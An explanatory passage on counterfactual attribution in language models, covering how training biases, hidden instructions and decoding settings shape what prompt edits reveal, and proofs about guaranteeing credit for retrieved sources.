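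Such interventions could resolve cases where deletion is inconclusive. For example, suppressing the features that carry the date from each of the two delivery emails might show whether the model used one email or both.

### Conditions that stay the same in every run

Experimenters who edit a prompt usually keep the model, its standing instructions and its settings the same, so comparing the outputs cannot show how these factors influenced them.

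Training is the largest cause that the prompt alone does not show. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) examined one maths problem in which the model's preference for a wrong answer came mostly from internal biases and very little from the reasoning in the prompt. The strongest source was the marker that opens every input. Because that marker is always there, removing words from the prompt would not expose the bias.

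Hidden instructions can change the effect of part of a prompt. Suppose a ticket seller's chatbot has a hidden instruction to include fees in every total. Removing the sentence about the fee from Ana's prompt changes the answer from £85 to £80, so that sentence passes the removal test. If another seller's chatbot is told to quote prices without fees, removing the same sentence has no effect. The result for the first chatbot is correct, but it depends on an instruction the user cannot see.

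The output also depends on how the software chooses tokens from the model's probabilities. Suppose an edit to the prompt lowers the probability of "yes" from 51% to 49%, and "no" is the only alternative. Software that always picks the most probable token will switch from "yes" to "no", while software that samples will output "yes" only two percentage points less often. If the edit instead lowers the probability from 90% to 60%, the output does not change when the software picks the most probable token, but "yes" becomes much less frequent when it samples.

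A counterfactual about one prompt therefore supports a claim only about that prompt, on that model, under those conditions. The conditions include the rest of the prompt. If Ana's prompt also said that the seller waives the fee for orders over £50, the fee sentence would no longer change the total. To support a general rule, such as "this model includes any fee that the prompt mentions", an experimenter has to say which prompts the rule covers and repeat the test on a sample of them. Even if the rule holds for all 20 prompts in a random sample, it may fail for up to about 14% of the rest, at the 95% confidence level.

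### Guaranteeing credit for every reply

A company that pays for the documents its chatbot retrieves may want a guarantee that the chatbot will credit every source that matters, whatever the user asks. In 2024, Livni and colleagues formalised this aim as counterfactual credit attribution, a condition on models that return a list of credited sources with each reply. Replies that do not credit a given source must have nearly the same distribution as the replies the model would give if that source were absent.

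*Barriers to Counterfactual Credit Attribution for Autoregressive Models* (Cohen and Zhang, 2026) applies the condition only to sources a model receives during use, such as retrieved documents or worked examples in a prompt, so training data goes uncredited. The condition handles the two delivery emails better than leave-one-out does. A model given only one of the emails would have to credit it, and the comparison includes the list of credits, so a model given both must credit at least one.

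A natural way to build such a model is to credit sources token by token and combine the lists. Cohen and Zhang prove that this can fail even if every token meets the condition perfectly. Their counterexample uses one document and replies of two letters. With 1% as the probability that a reply starts with "a", it looks like this:

| Reply | With the document | Without the document |
|---|---|---|
| aa | 0.5%, credited | Never |
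| ab | 0.5%, not credited | 1% |
| ba | 99%, credited | 99% |

"ab" is the only reply not credited to the document, so it makes up 100% of uncredited replies, compared with 1% of replies without the document. Most of this mismatch comes from crediting the document for "ba", where it makes no difference. Without that credit, "ab" would make up 0.5% of uncredited replies, which is much closer to 1% but not equal.

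They also prove that adding credits to an existing model, using only queries to it, can require a number of queries that grows exponentially with the length of the reply. In the proof, the document affects only the last bit of a reply, and only when the bits before it match one secret string. If that string has 40 bits, there are about 1.1 trillion possible strings to check. The document has almost no effect on the replies overall, yet the condition still requires the model to credit it in a fixed share of them. Cohen and Zhang question the definition for this reason. The theorem covers the worst case for the definition's strictest form, and looser versions may be easier to satisfy.
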